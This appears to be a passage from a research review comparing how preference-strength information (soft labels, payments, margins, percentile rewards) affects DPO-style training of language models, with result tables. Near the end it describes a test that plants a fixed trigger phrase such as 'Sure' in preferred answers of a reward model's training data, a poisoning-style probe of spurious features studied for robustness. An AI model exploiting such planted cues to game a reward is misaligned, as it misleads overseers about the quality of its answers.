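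The second experiment trained a real language model, Mistral-7B, on simulated preferences. A reward model's scores were used as the true quality of each answer. The graded method was given the exact score differences, while DPO was given only which answer scored higher. The graded method improved the average score 50% more than DPO did, and it scored higher after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. It did better mainly on pairs with large gaps. But the gaps it learned from contained no errors, and the same reward model also scored the results.

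The third experiment used the real payments. The next table shows how often each model chose the preferred answer on held-out pairs, first counting all pairs equally and then weighting them by payment. The main results use a β of 0.1.

| Penalty weight β | DPO, all pairs equal | Payments, all pairs equal | DPO, weighted | Payments, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
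| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

At 0.1, the two models chose the preferred answer about equally often, but the one trained on payments did better on the pairs that mattered more. We would expect this if strength labels change a model's priorities without making it better overall. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference instead, the advantage was similar, at 49.0% against 46.0%. DPO was better on differences of style (66.7% against 55.6%).

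The other rows weaken this interpretation. At β = 0.01, payments also improved the unweighted figure by 15 points, so the model had also become better at identifying which response was better. At β = 0.25, both models did much worse than chance. Changing β often affected the results more than changing the labels did. On Arena-Hard, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, so both models still nearly always lost.

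### The same verdicts with and without strength

The payment experiments that trained a language model changed the loss function as well as the labels. A fairer control would keep the squared error but give every pair the same target, as Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) does. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) includes such a control, though its labels come from an AI model instead of payments.

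A large PaLM 2 model gave each pair of answers a soft label. The researchers converted these soft labels into plain wins and losses for the methods that needed them, so every method trained on the same verdicts. Most soft labels for the original public data were above 0.95, which left little information about the strength of preferences, so the researchers also built new pairs of more closely matched answers.

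They used the soft label either to set a target for the gap or to control how much the pair counted. In the formulas below, c is a constant.

| Use of the soft label | Logarithmic loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −log σ(d) | (d − c)² |
| Sets the target | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | (d − (2p − 1)c)² |
| Sets the weight | −log σ((2p − 1)d) | (2p − 1)²(d − c)² |

Under the formulas in the last row, a pair labeled 0.5 has no effect on training. These formulas don't train the model to give weaker preferences smaller gaps, because the squared error has the same target for every pair and the logarithmic loss has no finite target.

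The next table gives the trained models' win rates against answers from the large PaLM 2 model. The last two rows are for versions of the planning data with fewer confident labels.

| Training data | Log loss: none | Target | Weight | Squared error: none | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 20.4% | 19.7% | 21.9% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
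| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 87.2% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 56.2% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Plans, most confident labels removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| Plans, mostly less confident labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 58.4% | 56.1% | 61.0% |

Using the soft label as a weight beat using plain wins and losses in all twelve comparisons, but using the same label as a target for the gap did so in only three. Whether the label helped or hurt therefore depended on how the method used it.

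For a pair with a label of 0.55 under the logarithmic loss, the target and weighted versions both widen the gap with a push of 0.05 when d is 0. If training on other pairs then raises d to 2, the target version narrows the gap with a push of 0.33, because a gap of 2 is far too large for a 55% preference. The weighted version still widens it slightly. The researchers suggest that fitting the preferences accurately can be the wrong goal for a model that writes by choosing its most probable words. In their tests, the target version was the best on average at predicting preference labels, including for answers from unfamiliar models, but it wrote worse answers.

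The gain from weighting can't come from more accurate labels, since the verdicts were identical. The soft labels measure the judge's confidence, so weighting may help by reducing the influence of doubtful verdicts, if those are wrong more often. The same AI judge also scored the trained models, so the weighted method may have learned to satisfy that judge's strongest preferences.

### Asking which preference is stronger

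Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid numbers altogether. An annotator looks at two pairs of answers and says in which pair the preference is stronger. The weaker pair's gap then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(d of the stronger pair − d of the weaker pair)

Training treats the weaker pair's gap as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Training also limits the margin to between 0 and 10.

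In the more realistic of their two experiments, Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare preferences drawn from 5,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by AI models. They used GPT-4.1's labels to train a Llama model with three billion parameters. The rival methods used either a fixed margin or the gaps between the dataset's scores. A separate reward model determined the win rates. The last two columns show how well each trained model's implied gaps matched the dataset's scores.

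| Method | Win rate against plain DPO | Same direction as the scores | Correlation with the score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 62.8% | 0.117 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 53.1% | 61.5% | 0.104 |
| Score gap as margin | 56.9% | 61.3% | 0.105 |
| Score gap as multiplier | 50.7% | 64.0% | 0.151 |
| Comparing preferences | 62.2% | 63.0% | 0.141 |

Comparing preferences produced the best answers but barely changed directional accuracy, so that doesn't explain the gain. More accurate gaps don't explain it well either, because the multiplier's implied gaps matched the scores best and its answers were still only slightly better than plain DPO's. That small improvement also conflicts with the soft-label results, where giving clear preferences more weight helped every time.

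A fixed margin of 1 contains no strength information and still produced a small gain. Margins may help partly because they widen gaps, which moves the policy further from its starting point. To test the strength information, Chittepu and colleagues kept the preferred answers the same and reversed some of the labels that marked which preference was stronger. These labels came from the dataset's scores, and with none reversed, the method had a win rate of 62.4%. The win rate fell as they reversed more labels, up to half of them, at which point the labels contain no information.

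Of the experiments with strength labels, this one comes closest to isolating their effect. But reversing half the labels at random both makes the margins meaningless and changes how much each pair counts in training, so we can't tell which change did the harm. Only the stronger pair in each comparison directly affects the policy's training. With the original labels and two comparisons for every pair in the dataset, the strongest pairs count about four times and the weakest hardly at all. After the reversal, all pairs count about equally.

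The researchers also tried reversing labels mainly where two preferences were similar in strength, as a human annotator might. The win rate stayed between 56% and 59% however much noise they added, which they interpret as robustness. But that range is below the 62.4% in the main experiment and not far above that experiment's 54.9% for a fixed margin. If the training was otherwise the same, even the mildest noise removed most of the benefit.

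Extra training is a less likely explanation for the method's success. The method made twice as many updates as its rivals, so Chittepu and colleagues trained the rivals for twice as long. The multiplier's win rate rose from 53.7% to 59.5% and the score margin's fell from 61.3% to 56.1%, both below the method's 62.4%. Comparing preferences also ranked first under a second reward model, but it led score margins by only 64.3% to 62.8% in a single run.

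Another version of the method compared every pair with two weaker ones, so that all pairs counted equally. It agreed with the scores about which response was better on 80.0% of test pairs, against 71.1% for the main version, but its win rate was only 57.8%. Agreement rose slightly when the researchers scrambled the strength labels, so the improvement over the main version came from the choice of pairs, not from the strength information.

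### Better labels and direct scores

Lee and colleagues tested whether a better AI labeller produces a better policy. They trained two summarisation policies on labels from the same PaLM 2 model, using a short prompt for one and a detailed prompt with written reasoning for the other. The labels agreed with human preferences 76.1% of the time with the short prompt and 78.0% with the detailed one. Human raters preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels by a significant margin.

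The reward model trained on the better labels was less accurate but trained the better policy. It picked the human-preferred summary 74.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the other reward model. Gap sizes may partly explain this, since written reasoning tends to make an AI judge's labels more extreme, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure the gaps. They also note that comparing two policies can't settle the question.

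The researchers then removed the reward model and used a judge's scores directly. During training, a small PaLM 2 model rated each summary from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. People preferred the resulting policy over one trained with a reward model on the same judge's labels 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length.

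Direct scores contain strength information, but so did the soft labels in the other version. Scoring directly also avoids the errors a reward model adds when it imitates the judge, and the judge doesn't become outdated as the policy's answers diverge from those in the reward model's training data. Any of these differences could explain the result.

In 2026, Choi and colleagues tested the opposite idea by replacing scores with ranks, and found a gain, as described earlier. Ranks carry no information about the strength of a preference, and the order of the answers stayed the same, so neither strength information nor better verdicts can explain the gain. The remaining explanations are the spacing of the scores and the size of the updates.

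### Changing the gaps but not the order

Choi and colleagues' experiment is one of a few that keep the order of the answers fixed and change only the distances between them. Razin and colleagues compressed a reward model's scores in this way and found that the policy improved more slowly. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed the distances more systematically in *InfAlign*.

One method replaces each answer's score with its percentile among the starting model's answers to the same prompt. If an answer scores higher than 80 of 100 sampled answers, its new score is 0.8. The conversion never reverses the order of two answers, and the percentiles depend only on how the original scores rank the answers. An evaluator that exaggerates or compresses gaps gives exactly the same training signal as an accurate one, as long as it ranks the answers correctly.

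Balashankar and colleagues then change the spacing to suit how people will use the model. If a developer will generate four answers and keep the best, the score is exp(10u), where u is the answer's percentile. The step from the 90th percentile to the top is then about 55 times as large as the step from the 50th to the 60th, so training concentrates on producing the occasional excellent answer. If an attacker will ask four times and use the most harmful answer, the score is −exp(−10u), which makes the steps at the bottom the largest.

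In tests with PaLM 2 models, these scores raised the win rate compared with the strongest rival method by up to 3% for the best of four answers on helpfulness, up to 8% for the best of four summaries, and up to 5% for the worst of four answers on harmlessness. One of the rivals used the raw scores from the same reward model. Even with no adjustment for repeated sampling, percentiles beat the rivals on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched the best of them on summaries.

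These comparisons avoid a problem that affects the experiments with margins. The researchers trained each policy with a range of penalty weights and compared win rates at the same drift from the starting model. Stretching all the gaps by the same factor has the same effect as weakening the penalty, so it can't explain the differences in win rate, and the relative sizes of the gaps must have mattered.

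This doesn't show that the raw gaps were wrong, because a win rate ignores how much better the winning answer is. Balashankar and colleagues prove that percentiles are the ideal reward for maximising the win rate when the model gives a single answer. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, percentiles also give every prompt roughly the same spread of scores, which discards the information that Whitfill and Slocum pay labellers to supply. The two approaches have different goals, and a test that counts wins will tend to favour percentiles. On helpfulness, though, the separate model that judged the answers also gave a higher average score to those from the model trained on percentiles.

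In another test, the researchers added a fixed phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred answers in a reward model's training data, then moved it to the worse answers in the test data. Reward models that used percentiles were more accurate than those that used raw scores, but this result is hard to interpret. Converting scores to percentiles can't reverse the order of two answers to a prompt, so the improvement must have another cause, such as ties between estimated percentiles or differences in how the researchers trained the models.

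Researchers created all the distortions in these experiments artificially, by compressing the scores, spacing them evenly, reshaping them with a formula or reversing labels at random. The closest thing to natural error is in GPT-4.1's preference comparisons, which disagreed with UltraFeedback's scores about a quarter of the time. But AI models produced those scores too, so the disagreements don't show which labels were wrong. None of the studies measured an AI evaluator's errors in judging gap size against human judgments and then trained one model with those errors and another without them.
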